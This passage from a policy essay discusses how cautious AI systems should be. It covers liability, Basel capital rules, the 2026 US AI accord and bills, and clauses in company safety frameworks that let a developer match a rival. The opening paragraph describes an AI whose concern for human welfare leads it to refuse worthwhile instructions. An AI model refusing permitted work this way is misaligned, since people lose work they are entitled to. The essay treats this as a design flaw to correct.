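Over-conservatism can also return if an AI cares about human welfare and extends its caution to that welfare. It may then refuse a worthwhile instruction that slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe. Paying the AI helps, because it could spend the money on making the catastrophe less severe. If it is 90% sure it could do so, it will accept an instruction that makes catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. It would have to be 99.9% sure to accept a thousandfold increase from a tiny starting risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore advises against combining this caution with a goal of maximizing welfare without constraints.

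The larger gap is that the scheme addresses an AI with the wrong goals but not one with mistaken beliefs. An AI that wrongly believes it is safe to open a valve in a chemical plant will open it, however careful it is with its own money. Preventing this requires the AI to be cautious about the world, at least on chosen questions such as whether an action causes harm, and customers will notice that kind of caution.

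### Liability for harm to outsiders

The reckless bettor who could pass three quarters of every loss to outsiders grew richer by 16% per bet. If the law made the bettor repay outsiders for those losses, this growth would fall to −0.24% per bet. Liability can therefore give a developer a reason to be cautious without an official choosing the set's radius.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes liability for severe harms as the backstop that would give a developer's other duties consequences. The paper also calls liability the hardest part to define, because the blueprint it examines states only a principle and does not yet set a workable standard.

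Liability is weakest for the disasters that call for the most pessimism, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. A developer worth $500 billion would expect to pay only $50 million of that. It would reject a safeguard that removes the risk for $200 million a year, even though the safeguard would prevent five times that much expected harm.

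The legal standard also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. Under that standard, a court would have to decide after a disaster whether, say, 95% confidence had been reasonable. If every competitor had used 95%, the defendant could argue that this was normal practice. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient on its own, and Amodei also wants regulation.

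In the United States, by contrast, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state proposals put more weight on transparency and less on liability after the controversy over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

### A confidence level set by a regulator

Banking shows what it looks like when a regulator fixes the level of caution. Under the international Basel rules of 2004, a large bank may estimate for itself how likely its borrowers are to default, but the rules set the confidence level. The bank must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in a thousand. The default rate it has to plan for is

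Φ( (z(p) + √ρ · z(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ) )

where p is the bank's estimate of the default rate in an average year, and ρ is how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, which the rules also specify. For company loans with p = 1%, ρ is about 0.19 and the bank must plan for a year in which 14% of them default.

The bank cannot change the 99.9% confidence level, but it supplies p. If it reports a p of 0.5% instead of 1%, the planned default rate falls to 9.8%. Assuming the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, its required capital falls from 5.9% to 4.2% of the amount lent, before an adjustment for the length of the loans. Lowering the confidence level to about 99.7% would have had the same effect. The German banks in the previous section, whose models underestimated defaults, could weaken their protection this way while the legal confidence level stayed at 99.9%.

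Regulators can catch some of this. For trading losses, they have compared a bank's daily estimates with its results over 250 days. Losses should exceed a correct 99% estimate on two or three of those days. Under the 1996 rules, a bank whose losses exceeded its estimates on ten or more days had to hold a third more capital. No such test works for a 99.9% annual standard, because losses would exceed a correct estimate only about once in a thousand years. In 2017, regulators added a cruder protection: a bank cannot use its own models to reduce its measured risk below 72.5% of what a standard method gives.

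A law that required β to be at least 0.99 would leave an AI developer even more freedom than a bank has, because the developer would still choose the world-models and their prior weights. In the first section's example, two ways of building a 95% set led to opposite decisions from the same hundred trials. A regulator would need examiners who could inspect these choices, and AI has no accepted standard method that could serve as a floor. Test records would also not include the disasters that call for an extreme β.

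### The American proposals of 2026

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Two weeks earlier, a coalition of campaign groups had asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

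Three bills before Congress go further than the accord. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and judge the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest. The table lists the bills alongside Amodei's proposals and an essay that OpenAI's leaders published the same day as his.

| Proposal | Would it bind companies? | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Internal controls, audits, board oversight |
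| FRONTIER Act | Partly, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent testing, power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent testing, government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Government safety standards and testers, limits on capability growth, liability to third parties |
| Amodei's proposals | Yes, if enacted | Testing, power to block training, capability thresholds, a waiting period |
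| OpenAI's essay | Names no enforcer | Limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people |

Judging by their summaries, none of these sets a confidence level, a radius or any other measure of how cautiously a model must decide. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because an agency could write such a requirement into its safety standards. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

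The most precise number in Amodei's plan, as Parekh reports it, is the 60 to 90 days a developer would wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which it calls an experiment and not a permanent commitment. A wait gives people time to find faults, but a company could follow it exactly and still release an agent with a very small uncertainty set.

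Amodei's capability thresholds would do more in the race model. An agency would block models that pass a threshold without matching gains in safety, which would set a minimum s for every team. The most capable team would still win, so no team would lose its place by meeting the minimum. But rivals outside the law's reach would not have to meet it and could gain ground. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a sixth to a half of that lead.

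### Clauses about rivals

Where the law sets no level of caution, any limit on narrowing the set comes from the companies' own safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules requiring developers to implement and publish such frameworks. A law of that kind holds a company to the framework it wrote, including any exceptions in it.

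OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. To use it, the company would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

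That reasoning holds for some kinds of misuse but not for an AI's own mistakes. If one chatbot already explains how to make a weapon, a second adds little, because the attacker can use the first. But if a rival's agent has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a developer follows the rival in narrowing its own agent's uncertainty set until that agent is equally risky, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 19%, assuming the risks are independent.

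The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage. If two companies both kept to it, neither could lower its safeguards first or go below the other, so they could not push each other into weaker protection. But a competitor with no such clause can keep lowering its safeguards, and OpenAI's text would let OpenAI lower its own each time, staying slightly more protective, provided that OpenAI itself judged the added risk to be small.
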